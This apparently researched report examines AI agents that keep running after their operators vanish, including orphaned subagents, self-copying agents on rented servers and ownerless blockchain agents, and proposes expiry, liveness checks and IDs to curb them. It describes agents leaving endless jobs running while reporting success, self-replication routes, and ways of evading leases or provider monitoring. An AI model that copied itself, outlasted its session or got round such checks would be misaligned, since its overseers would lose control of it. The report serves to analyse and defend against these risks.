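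These figures measure only posting, and an agent that leaves Moltbook may still be working elsewhere. Many accounts probably never had an agent behind them. But once an agent was set up, it could post without any effort from its operator. As Zerhoudi and colleagues explain, the site's set-up instructions told an OpenClaw agent to add Moltbook to its timer's checklist and visit every half hour. If operators had commonly lost interest but left their agents running, many of those agents should have kept posting. The steep fall suggests that most operators turned their agents off or removed the task, or that something else soon stopped the agents.

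The Moltbook agents that kept running still had some direction, even if their operators had stopped checking on them. At each visit, an agent downloaded a file of instructions from the site and followed it step by step. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a redesign of this file after 1 March halved the number of posts per day. Whoever controls such a file can still direct an abandoned agent, but only while the agent keeps fetching it.

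### Computers whose owners do not know

An agent may also run on a computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. The owner pays for the electricity and has no reason to turn the agent off, so the computer may remain available to it for years. The Cline attack looked like an example, since Lemmer-Webber believed it had left OpenClaw running unnoticed on many of about 4,000 machines.

The evidence points to a much smaller effect. The figure of about 4,000 comes from the security company StepSecurity and is for downloads of the altered version during the eight hours it was available. Automated systems that build and test software also download such tools, so the number of people affected was probably lower. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

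The installed copies were also probably not running. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the attack did not install or start OpenClaw's Gateway as a background service, which an agent needs to keep running. He thought the attack had "more the character of a prank". Some copies may well remain on disk. The instructions from Cline's maker, in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), gave one command to update Cline and another to remove OpenClaw, so anyone who ran only the first still has the program.

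Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, shows how long a program can last on computers whose owners have not noticed it. Infected machines regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. Security companies and researchers registered addresses on the list before the attackers could, then counted the infected machines that contacted them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten studied these records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) and found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders took over the addresses, even though the attackers had abandoned the worm.

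Conficker avoided most of the limits in the table because it needed no money, provider account or model. It ran on computers that people kept for other reasons, and an infection ended only when somebody cleaned or replaced the machine. If a criminal instead installed an agent that relies on a closed model on thousands of computers and then disappeared, the provider could stop every copy by closing the criminal's account. Otherwise, the copies would stop when the credit ran out.

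The University of Toronto's experimental worm comes closer, because it ran its own model on infected machines. But running a model slows and heats a computer, which an owner may notice. Conficker used so little power that most owners had no such warning. An abandoned worm of the Toronto kind might therefore leave fewer surviving copies, though each could still find new ways to spread.

### Feral agents

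Hu and Fangting argue that the longest-lasting abandoned agents will be on blockchains. They call these agents "feral", after domestic animals that establish themselves in the wild. The agent keeps trading as before if its owner dies, loses the key that controls it, or belongs to a DAO whose token holders have stopped voting.

They expect the agent's behaviour to drift from what its owner wanted. Small changes add up because nobody notices or corrects them. The agent accumulates memories and may modify itself, and the market favours whatever behaviour covers the agent's costs. Eventually, they argue, the owner's original goal no longer describes what the agent does. The agent need not malfunction to cause harm. They compare it to free-ranging cats, which kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they hunt well.

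Evidence from Moltbook suggests that an agent without an owner might repeat itself more and more instead of developing new aims. Lai and colleagues found that agents' posts there became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like one another's. The owners of agents that stayed varied tended to give them new material and to step in when the output became repetitive, and an agent without an owner would get no such help. But the study was observational, and its agents still had owners and did not have to earn money to survive. Spore.fun's agents did have to earn money to survive, and their descendants diverged.

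Hu and Fangting say that an agent on a blockchain cannot die and "can only go bankrupt". A program on Ethereum pays a fee for each action but no ongoing charge for storage, so an empty wallet stops it without deleting it, and a payment from anyone can restart it, even decades later. Ordinary agents can also restart after a late payment, but only while someone still stores their files.

An agent's wallet and its programs on the blockchain can outlast its operator, but its model, memory and software usually run on ordinary servers. If nobody pays for the server, the host may delete the files, and a key that existed only in the server's sealed hardware may be lost too. A stranger could still send money to the wallet, but that would not restore anything able to spend it.

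*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) acknowledges a similar weakness in today's chatbots that imitate the dead, which "die when a server bill lapses". It points out that companies such as Venice.ai sell access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, so an agent could buy its own model calls after its owner's death. The agent would then not need its owner's bank card, but it would still depend on a company willing to sell to it.

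### The inheritance proposal

Hu and Fangting's remedy is a fictional technical standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. It would require every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirmed the owner's death, the heir would have a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir did not, verified humans would vote on a new owner, and if too few voted, the agent would become common property.

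They then attacked their own design, using language models to help them play both attacker and defender. A thief could forge evidence of a death and take over a living person's agents. Someone holding a dead owner's keys could conceal the death and keep the agents' income. A valuable agent that passed automatically to an heir would give the heir a motive to murder the owner. An agent might hire people to pose as its owner and heir, and so inherit itself. Stricter checks would make some of these attacks harder, but the standard would bind only agents whose makers chose to adopt it.

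All of this is speculative design, a method that uses invented products and documents to expose problems early. No such registry exists, and no agent has inherited itself. But the proposal builds on real ones such as ERC-7878, a 2025 Ethereum proposal that lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and name executors. Unlike a token, an agent would keep trading while the executors sorted out the estate.

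Some people may want an agent to outlive them. Hu and Long built a working website where visitors answer an AI interviewer's questions and draft instructions for an agent that would act after their death. One participant wanted it to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones, to avoid looking "worse dead than I did alive". Another, from a Chinese tradition of honouring ancestors, wanted grandchildren to send the agent money, which it could spend on its own upkeep. The website only simulates these agents and has never activated one for a dead person.

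In their design, the agent would receive an endowment and spend no more than the endowment earned. An agent that costs $5 a day to run costs $1,825 a year, so with a 4% return it would need about $45,600. But an agent that used six cents' worth of a cheap model each day, on a server costing $5 a month, would need only about $2,050, which many people could afford. If prices and returns held steady, a lack of money would not shut the agent down, though its host could still close and its software could still break.

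### Whether any agent has done it

Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent that kept acting for months after its operator vanished. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous but still answering its messages. TEE_HEE's makers could turn it off, and its later history is unclear. The agents on Spore.fun depended on token holders and a company that hosted them.

NDTV's *I Love You* (2026) relays a self-described AI researcher's unverified account of a much shorter absence. The researcher had been ill and reportedly went to bed without telling two OpenClaw agents on a laptop. The agents reportedly spent six hours trying to reach their operator, sending more than 60 messages, searching the laptop for an address and emergency contacts, and looking for ways to alert the emergency services. They could not make phone calls, but the operator says they now can. Ruth's agent went on bidding for maps, but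 if this story is true, some agents may draw attention to an operator's disappearance.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, so none of its agents has had much more than a year to outlast its operator. Company records may also mislead. Help Net Security, citing Nudge's data, reports that logs often show the name of the employee whose credentials an agent uses. If that employee left and the account stayed open, the agent's activity could make it look as if the employee still worked there.

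## Whether agents create other agents that nobody tracks

So far, the number of ungoverned agents has depended on how many operators lose interest, lose access or die. If agents often start other agents that keep running, a single inattentive operator could leave behind dozens. Agents in OpenClaw and in programming tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already routinely start other agents, called subagents, to handle parts of large jobs.

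### What a parent passes to its child

Suppose somebody asks an agent to check a large program for security flaws. The agent writes a brief for each part and passes it to the framework, which opens a new session with its own conversation. A child agent in each session does the work and returns a summary, and the parent agent combines the summaries into an answer.

A child agent in Claude Code normally cannot see its parent's conversation. According to Anthropic, it receives its task, the project's standing instructions and some details of its environment. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says it also has the parent's tools and permissions by default. In OpenClaw, parent and child share credentials, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* says no setting can separate an agent's logins from the shared ones. The child therefore has no money of its own, and its model calls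 are billed to the operator's account.

OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* explains that in May 2026, a subagent received the files describing its parent agent's persona, name and user. By September, it received only the operating instructions, according to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A subagent is now usually a temporary worker with its parent's credentials, and starting one does not copy the parent's persona.

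### How a child becomes an orphan

The word "orphan" comes from operating systems. On Linux, when a program ends before another program it started, the system assigns the second program a new parent, usually the first process that ran when the machine started. The new parent clears away the orphan's record once the orphan finishes, but does not stop it from running. *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a bug report about the code editor Cursor, describes several software tests started by an agent that kept running at full speed after the user closed Cursor, with no window to show them.

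A subagent can similarly lose its parent when the parent crashes or its session closes. A parent that is still running can also lose track of its subagents. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so the framework replaces a long conversation with a summary, which may leave out the subagents. According to Claude World's *agent teams session afterlife*, an unofficial blog post, such a summary leaves a lead agent in Claude Code without information on which of its agents are still running or what each was doing. The framework may still have the subagents' records on disk, but the parent has to look for them.

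An agent may also schedule a child agent to start after the current conversation ends. Claude Code's "routines", for example, run sessions on a timer in Anthropic's cloud, so the user's computer does not need to be on.

Orphaned agents are harder to find than orphaned operating system processes but easier to cut off. An operating system lists every process on the machine, so the machine's owner can find an orphan and end it. No such list covers agents on several machines, and a scheduled agent has no process until its timer fires. Orphaned agents are easier to cut off because a process needs only a computer, while a subagent usually also needs somebody to pay for its model.

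### Bug reports about leftover subagents

Some reports describe leftover agents. SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* reposts a complaint that Claude Code's subagents stayed in memory after the main session crashed, timed out or ended normally. *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026) describes a similar fault on a Mac, which Cursor's support staff attributed to their own product because it did not occur in the Mac's ordinary terminal. A leftover process is not necessarily a working agent, because one that has finished its task takes up memory but makes no model calls.

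Other reports concern helper programs that connect an agent to its tools. Vaughan (2026), in *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem*, describes how Codex ended a finished subagent's shell commands but not its helpers, so every subagent left a set running. Google's programming tool Antigravity had the same problem, according to *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*. Most of its helpers used two or three megabytes of memory, but one used about 65, enough to fill the memory of a 16-gigabyte computer after roughly 250 conversations. These helpers contain no model and can't decide to do anything, so they are a nuisance but not ungoverned agents.

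The screen also doesn't reliably show users which agents are running. In the Cursor forum thread *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, Cursor listed subagents as working although they had finished and no process existed, and restarting the program did not clear them. *CLI*, another thread on the forum, attributes similar entries to interrupted requests. These entries were more noticeable with GPT-5.6 Sol because that model started many more subagents at once, especially overnight.

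An interface can also show a subagent as gone or stopped while it is still running, which is more worrying than the reverse. *Subagents and nested subagents disappear from chat pane but still running* reports that subagents disappeared from view during jobs of more than half an hour, leaving the user no way to navigate back to the parent agent. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, Cursor's staff explain that a subagent marked "Stopped" is generally still running. An operator who trusted that label could unknowingly leave an agent running unattended.

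### Endless jobs in Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* gives better evidence of what agents do when nobody tells them to finish, because the researchers could inspect the machines. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to get their agents stuck in a loop, each time through someone who did not own the agents.

In the first attempt, an agent had to check its files until they stopped changing. It waited about three minutes, found no more changes and ended the job. In the second, the agent had to write the time of each check into the file it was watching. This request produced two background scripts with no end condition. When the researcher asked what ten such jobs would do, the agent warned that they would waste resources and be hard to stop later. It then left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

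In the third attempt, two agents were asked to compare notes. One of them, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began publishing its source code to compare it with the other's. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. The fourth attempt led to the nine-day exchange of messages, during which the agents designed a protocol for working together. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

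None of these attempts created an independent agent, because the scripts had no model and the timed job belonged to Flux. But the attempts show that a brief request from a stranger can leave a permanent job on the operator's server while the agent reports success. If the same agents had started subagents as carelessly as they started scripts, their operator would have had to find and stop each one.

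The experiment followed a false alarm. The owner of two agents had seen them replying to each other, panicked and shut down Flux. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose an agent starts three children, each child starts three more, and so on. The total down to depth d is

1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3^d = (3^(d+1) − 1) / 2

This gives 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents at depth two and 88,573 at depth ten, where two-thirds of the agents belong to the last generation. If each agent used 50 cents' worth of model calls, the whole depth-ten tree would cost about $44,000.

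A depth limit prevents this by stopping the last permitted generation from creating more agents. With a limit of three layers below the first agent, the tree stops at 40 agents. The limit would not help if a child agent could schedule a new main session, because the depth count would restart from zero.

A shared budget limits the tree's growth whatever its shape. If each agent costs 50 cents, a $20 budget for the whole tree pays for 40 agents. The agents must all draw on the same $20, because a separate 50-cent allowance for each would permit all 88,573.

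A concurrency cap limits how many agents run at the same time. If 20 can run at once and each takes ten minutes, up to 2,880 can run in a day, and the tree of 88,573 agents would take about a month to run. The cap gives an operator time to notice but does not limit the total number of agents.

Runaway bills from agents that start other agents are hard to document. *Claude Code v2.1.172* describes a financial services team that received a $47,000 invoice after using 23 subagents. That would be over $2,000 per subagent, and the story gives neither the team's name nor a source, so it is best treated as a rumour. The DN42 agent's $6,531 bill is well documented, but that agent kept renting machines and did not start other agents.

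### What the frameworks do by default

| | OpenClaw, September 2026 | Claude Code, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of subagents | Five | Three |
| Subagents running at once | Eight | 20 in a session |
| When a parent finishes | Its children keep running | In a terminal, a subagent waits for its children; in automated runs, a background child may outlast it |
| After a restart | Recently interrupted children resume by themselves | The operator can reopen the session and resume them |
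| Old records | Unfinished runs drop off the active list, normally after two hours | Transcripts are deleted after 30 days |

OpenClaw and Claude Code have changed their depth limits in opposite directions. In May, OpenClaw's subagents could not start subagents of their own unless the operator changed a setting, but by September the default allowed five layers. Claude Code had a fixed limit of five layers in July and a default of three by late November, though operators can now raise it. Anthropic says a session has no limit on the total number of subagents it can start over time.

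OpenClaw's cap of eight may not limit the total number of subagents running at once. One version of its documentation calls the cap global, which would limit the total to eight, but another applies it separately to each session that starts children. Under the second version, each agent can have five active children by default, so five full layers would contain 3,905 subagents.

OpenClaw records which parent started each child, and an operator can cancel the whole tree by typing a stop command in the main chat. OpenClaw reports an error if some children don't stop. But when a parent finishes or runs out of time, its children keep running. In May, OpenClaw set no time limit on a child's run unless the operator or the parent chose one. The two-hour rule is meant to remove dead entries, but it could also hide a child that is still working and stop counting it towards the limits on its session.

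Some of this persistence is deliberate. Anthropic's *agent view*, for example, lets users start several sessions and close the window while the work continues. Agents can also create more agents than their operator expected. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code's experimental "agent teams" feature is turned on, teams can form without a request for one. Cloudflare's *Sub-agents* describes separate commands to abort a child agent and to delete it, so a developer who forgets them will have child agents left to clean up.

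### An agent that copies itself to a rented server

Copying persona files to another machine creates a more durable agent than starting a subagent does. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to put a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, which rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its persona files across and starts the new agent. The next morning Alice has two BobClaws with the same character and aims, and the second will keep running if she closes the first.

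Alice asked for that copy, but careless wording could produce copies she did not ask for. Suppose she had instead written in BobClaw's persona files that it should always keep a spare copy running. The spare would have the same instruction and would start another. If every copy started one more each day, there would be 1,024 after ten days. At $5 a month for each server, Alice would owe about $5,000 a month, but DigitalOcean would probably stop the growth much earlier by refusing to rent her more machines. There is no confirmed case of persona files spreading by accident in this way.

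A copy also has to behave like the original. The April 2026 forum post *persona self replication experiment* tested whether a persona could move to another model. The experimenters took an "awakened" persona from Reddit, which tells a chatbot that it exists to become something and not to serve, and trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to favour that persona. With help from Claude, this version specified what a successor should preserve and produced 50 training conversations. The experimenters then trained a fresh GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, on these conversations.

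They then asked the original to pick out its own answer from pairs in which the other answer came from a copy. When both had the persona's written instructions, the original picked correctly 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, neither clearly better than guessing. Without those instructions, it recognised the new GPT-4o as different in 49 of 50 cases.

An untrained GPT-4o given the same instructions fooled the original in 39 of 50 cases, so the written instructions seem to have mattered more to this test than the training did. According to the post, however, copying a prompt to another model does not reliably reproduce a persona. The experiment covered one persona and used the model itself as the judge. Because the experimenters supplied the helper, the accounts and the training, the experiment shows that a persona can be portable, but not that it can find a server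 and stay there.

### Why most orphans end with their parent's account

Subagents and BobClaw's copy both depend on somebody else's account to pay for them. If the provider closes that account, they all stop. Each additional agent also uses up the account's money faster. The abandoned agent whose $600 of credit would have lasted 120 days would run out after 20 days if it had five equally expensive orphans. Runaway spawning would therefore produce more ungoverned agents for a shorter time, unless the account charges a card that nobody checks.

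Most subagents also have a task that ends. A subagent assigned to check part of a program returns a summary and stops when it finishes, even if nobody remembers starting it. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were far more persistent, but they lacked the permissions to launch more agents.

To survive, a population of agents would need members with separate sources of money, models and machines, so that no single supplier could stop them all by refusing service. The agents would also have to start new copies at least as fast as old ones stopped, and the new copies would have to be able to copy themselves too. Automaton's child agents have their own wallets, but its maker was still paying for much of the computing. The University of Toronto's worm met more of these conditions because it carried an open-weight model and ran on its victims' computers, though only on a test network. A lease would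 work against such a population only if the copies could not renew one another's leases.

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that natural selection would begin once copying became common. Agents often rewrite their own persona files, and any change that led to more surviving copies would spread, whether or not anyone intended it. The essay proposes testing whether an agent can open and fund a hosting account, keep itself running there for a week and make further copies, and how often it tries to do so. It credits RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, with first describing this kind of copying. Success at the funding step would matter most, because an agent that can pay for a copy from its own earnings no longer depends on an account that its operator or a bank can close.

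## Whether expiry, liveness checks and revocation can tie agents to owners

The account that pays for an agent can stay open for years after the operator has gone, because somebody has to decide to close it. With a technical tie to an owner, the agent instead stops unless somebody acts to keep it running. Programmers have used the simplest ties for decades, and these could stop most agents whose operators forget them or die. But an operator who wants an agent to have no owner can remove any tie that exists only in the agent's software.

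### Credentials that expire

An agent shows a credential whenever it uses a service. An ordinary key works until someone cancels it, but a short-lived credential expires at a set time. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes a sample credential for an email agent. It names the issuer, the individual agent and the user who delegated the work. It allows the agent to read email, draft messages and view a calendar, and it expires 24 hours after issue. A service that receives it checks the issuer's digital signature, the expiry time and the permitted actions. After 24 hours, the service refuses the agent, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

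Expiry also deals with credentials that outlive their agent. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*, which presents the argument of the compliance company Sprinto, warns that an agent can disappear from a company's inventory months before its credentials do. Shared credentials are the hardest to clean up, because nobody knows which programs still need them. The article recommends using credentials that cover a single action where possible, since these leave nothing to revoke later. It also suggests checking whether anything acted under an agent's identity after the company disabled it, which would show that something is still running.

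However, expiry ties an agent to an owner only if renewal requires the owner, and a program can often renew its credentials without help. Many services give it a second, longer-lasting credential, which it uses to get a new short-lived one whenever the old one expires. Such an agent could outlast its operator by years, even if each short-lived credential lasts only an hour.

*AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf, assumes that the person consents at the time and that the program deals with one service. An agent may act long after the person has left, and may use several services for one task. Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore either let the agent reuse the person's own credential, which makes the agent indistinguishable from the person, or give it a key that has broad access and never changes. A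 safer design keeps the real keys in a vault and gives the agent only references to them. An agent like Ruth's would then lose its spare keys as well as its main one when the vault stopped responding.

### Leases and liveness checks

A lease gives its holder a right for a limited time, after which the holder has to ask again. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea in *Leases* for workstations that kept temporary copies of files from a central server. When a workstation opens a file, the server sends a copy with a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. The workstation can use its copy for those ten seconds before it has to check with the server again. If the workstation has crashed when somebody wants to change the file, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change, without anyone having to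 find out what happened to the workstation.

Short leases add little traffic. Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep the copies consistent to a tenth of its level without leases. Making the lease permanent would have reduced the server's total traffic by only about 4% more. Renewing an agent's lease every day would likewise take almost no computing power, but it would demand much more attention from the person who has to approve it.

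Their guarantees assume that machines may crash or lose contact but will not break the protocol. A workstation that ignored the end of its lease could keep using an outdated file. Similarly, if an agent's own software tracks its lease, someone can edit that software so that the agent keeps running after the lease ends. The lease is much harder to evade if the party that supplies the server, the model or the money tracks it instead.

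An agent could also renew its own lease forever, which would show only that the agent was running. A liveness check makes the renewal depend on a person:

1. The company that issues the agent's credentials sends the operator a question through a channel that the agent cannot use.
2. The operator answers, for example by touching a small security key plugged into a computer.
3. The company records the time of the answer.
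4. It renews the agent's credential only while that answer is recent enough.

If the operator doesn't reply, the credential expires without any action by the company. The separate channel matters because many OpenClaw agents can read their operator's email and could answer an emailed question themselves.

OpenClaw's heartbeat does the opposite of a liveness check, because it keeps the agent going unless somebody turns it off.

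OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) suggests that agents could periodically "time out" until a human has reviewed and reauthorised them. This requires more of the operator than pressing a key, but the operator may still only glance at the agent. OpenAI warns that approvals can turn into a "rubber stamp", as happened in June 2026 when its own staff let a flagged test run continue. MJ Rathbun's operator would also have passed a liveness check, having answered the agent's messages throughout. Such a check shows only whether an operator is still there, not whether they understand what the agent is doing.

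### The eight-day limit

Suppose Ruth's host had required an answer from her every seven days, and had let her agent run only with a credential that lasted 24 hours. She answers at noon on Monday and dies that afternoon. The host keeps renewing the credential for the rest of the week. It issues the last one just before noon on the following Monday, and that credential runs out just before noon on Tuesday. The agent therefore stops within eight days, although Ruth had paid the rent for much longer. In general,

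longest run = time allowed between answers + lifetime of a credential

which here is 7 + 1 = 8 days. Most operators would disappear partway through a week and partway through a credential's life, so the average is about four days.

At that average, only one or two of the 120 agents a year whose operators die would be running at any moment, compared with 360 if each lasted three years. But the limit holds only if the agent cannot get around the company that enforces it. If Ruth's main model provider had run the check instead of her host, the agent would have switched to her spare key at the second provider.

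Asking the operator more often shortens the limit but also stops more agents that are still useful. The table is for an operator who answers just before leaving for a two-week holiday, ignores every question while away, and uses 24-hour credentials.

| An answer is due every | Answers a year | Longest run after the operator disappears | Days the agent is off during the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
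| Day | 365 | 2 days | 12 |
| 7 days | 52 | 8 days | 6 |
| 30 days | 12 | 31 days | None |
| 90 days | 4 | 91 days | None |

People also miss questions when they are at home. An operator who misses one in fifty would lose the agent about once a year if asked weekly and about seven times a year if asked daily. Some operators would get annoyed and write a script to answer for them, which would make the check worthless.

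Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. OpenAI describes an agent that stops after inviting only two of the five people needed for a meeting. It suggests that agents prepare for this, perhaps with a script to tell the two guests that the meeting may not happen. It also notes that stopping a faulty agent could do more harm than good if the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

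Operators could avoid some of these problems by naming a deputy who can answer for them. If Ruth had named her daughter, the agent would have kept running through Ruth's holidays, and the daughter would have known about it when Ruth died. Companies can attach the duty to a job instead of a person, so the questions go to whoever takes over the job when an employee leaves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on identifying one decisive person after something goes wrong.

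The interval could also vary with what the agent is doing. Ruth's agent might need an answer from her every week to bid on maps or write to sellers, but only every quarter to search the listings. If she didn't answer during a long holiday, the agent would stop bidding and writing to sellers until she returned, but it could keep searching.

When one agent starts another, the child's lease must never outlast the parent's. If the parent has five hours left, the child gets at most five hours, and that lease can be extended only through the parent's. Sibling agents then cannot keep one another running, and the whole tree of subagents stops by the same deadline. OpenAI similarly recommends that the original user be able to shut down every subagent.

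### Revocation and agent IDs

Eight days is too long to wait when an agent is attacking people, so an issuer also needs a way to cancel a credential early. One method is a revocation list. Each credential has a serial number, and when somebody reports a problem, the issuer adds that number to a signed list. Services download the list at intervals, or ask the issuer about each credential as it arrives, and refuse any that have been revoked. A service that updates its copy every six hours may accept a revoked credential for up to six hours. A service that cannot reach the issuer must either refuse every agent or risk accepting some whose credentials have been revoked.

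Revocation can stop an agent that somebody has already caught, but it fails when an operator disappears and nobody notices the problem. Nobody would have reported Ruth's agent to the issuer on the day she died. Expiry covers that case because it doesn't require a report. Short-lived credentials also keep the revocation list short, since the issuer can remove a credential's number once the credential has expired.

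Anyone who catches an agent needs a way to identify it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, much as each aircraft has a tail number. The ID would contain a unique string and could link to other information, such as past incidents or other agents the instance has started.

Chan and colleagues give an example close to the case of an unattended agent. A user's agent collects recommendations from many websites, then begins spamming forums and attacking other agents without the user's knowledge. A forum that cancels the agent's login protects only itself. If each website instead reports the same ID to the company that runs the agent, that company can connect the reports, investigate, shut the agent down and tell the user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the company might ignore the reports.

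An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to a website, but encrypted connections prevent this. An attacker could also invent an ID and attribute it to a trusted company, which digital signatures would expose. To stop attackers from attaching somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent, the company has to bind the ID to each message the agent sends. Links between parent and child agents are easier to evade, because a user can copy the text of one session into a new one by hand.

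An ID may identify an agent but not the person or company behind it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "identity binding" for verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that existing identity systems can show that an agent is genuine and where to find it, but do not cryptographically tie its actions to a human who is liable for them.

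*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes linking an agent to its user through separate credentials for the user, the agent and the permission the user has given it. It distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. Scott Shambaugh would have needed a global identifier to trace the agent that attacked him, because it used several model providers and published on a website none of them owned.

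### What organisations have adopted

Standards for delegating work to agents are mostly drafts. According to *AI Identity*, by April 2026 there was no widely used credential format that carried a verifiable chain of permission from a person to an agent and from that agent to the next. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, had an early draft called AIMS. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, has an "on-behalf-of" method that exchanges the user's credential for a separate one, so the agent doesn't have to impersonate the user. The 24-hour sample credential comes from a proposal, not an adopted standard.

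Record-keeping is further along. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of an agent's actions. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents an identity and a reputation that they can carry between services. Sprinto's customers list each AI system in a registry with a named owner. Instead of deleting a system from the registry, they have to take it through a formal process that can require the owner's approval.

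Some existing laws also help. Banks have to verify their customers, so an agent that spends from a bank account leaves a trail to a person. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but not who owns it. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that an ID could become part of that notice.

These measures all make it easier to find out who was behind an agent, but as described, none would stop an agent when its operator stopped responding.

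Agent IDs could spread without a law. Websites gradually moved to encrypted connections after browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites and a service called Let's Encrypt made the certificates they needed free and automatic. Chan and colleagues imagine a similar service for people who run their own agents. Websites could also offer agents with IDs a faster, simpler interface and limit how often other agents can use the ordinary one. In 2025, Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might not last. Agents struggled with websites designed for people at the time, but they would have less reason to identify themselves if they learned to use those websites well.

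### Who has to enforce the tie

OpenClaw's developers could add a liveness check to the framework and turn it on by default, but anyone could delete it because the code is public. The fictional inheritance standard by Hu and Fangting has the same weakness, since it applies only to those who choose to follow it.

A voluntary check might still reach the largest group, the operators who merely neglect their agents. Nearly all of them would probably accept a safety feature they never had to think about, but a weekly question requires attention, and some of those who already turn off approvals would turn off the check too.

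To bind an unwilling operator, the check has to belong to somebody who supplies what the agent needs.

| Origin | Framework | Model provider | Host | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Only if the person leaves the check in | If the agent needs a closed model | If the person rents the machine | If the agent pays by card or from a bank account |
| Ownerless design | Only if the designer builds the check in | If the agent needs a closed model | If the agent runs on a rented machine, even with sealed keys | In part, where a company can freeze the agent's cryptocurrency |
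| Neglect or abandonment | Yes, if the check is on by default | If the agent needs a closed model | If the operator rents the machine | If the agent pays by card or from a bank account |
| Runaway spawning | Yes, if a child's lease ends with its parent's | While the agents share an account | If the agents run on rented machines | While the agents share an account |
| Escape from a laboratory | No | No, because the model runs its own weights | If the model rents a machine and does not break into one | Only for what the model buys |

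Hosts can stop more agents than anyone else can, because even an agent with sealed keys or irrevocable weights has to run somewhere. But they have little reason to act. Customers who have paid in advance and never complain are good for business, and a host that required them to respond every week would lose business to one that did not. OpenAI suggests that companies and data centres able to stop a harmful agent could bear some of the responsibility if they fail to. That would give hosts a reason to act, but an agent running on its operator's home computer has no outside host to hold responsible.

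Model providers and payment services have more customers to monitor and less certainty about which of them are agents. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosts look for servers that frequently call language models, that model providers learn to recognise requests from self-copying agents, and that payment services consider stricter identity checks when they detect an agent. It notes that agents could hide from a provider by splitting a task into requests that each look harmless. Qu and colleagues add another warning sign, unusual patterns in automated server purchases.

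Payment in cryptocurrency weakens the financial tie, because nobody can disable a wallet on the blockchain. Some companies can still intervene. Hu and Fangting mention that issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money) can freeze funds, and compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can eradicate. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control will affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. They say the same of legal liability, which deters people who expect to be found.

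Hosts and model providers could also make a liveness check harder to remove by refusing to serve any agent that can't prove its code contains one. The sealed hardware behind TEE_HEE, which lets an agent keep secrets from its developer, can also prove to outsiders which code it is running. This would work only with hosts and providers that required the proof, and an agent could look for others that didn't.

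### Privacy and gatekeepers

Tying agents to people would make anonymous use harder. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that this could expose people to harassment, discourage whistleblowers and make it harder to express new ideas. Even an ID without a name can reveal who the user is, because an agent that runs for months leaves a record of what that person buys, reads and asks about. An attacker who obtained such records could pick out wealthy users and plant malicious instructions on the websites their agents visit.

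One reply is to keep the owner's name from most people who deal with the agent. An intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations, or could confirm only that a real person is responsible. OpenAI proposes that identification stay optional in many circumstances, while a bank or a service that handles private data could require it. Such a requirement would not have helped Shambaugh, because his attacker needed only a blog and a GitHub account.

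The objection applies more to identifiers than to liveness checks. A host can check that the person who set up an agent is still responding without knowing who that person is. MJ Rathbun's operator could have proved every week that they still held the right security key, and the host could have forwarded Shambaugh's complaint, without the host or Shambaugh learning the operator's name.

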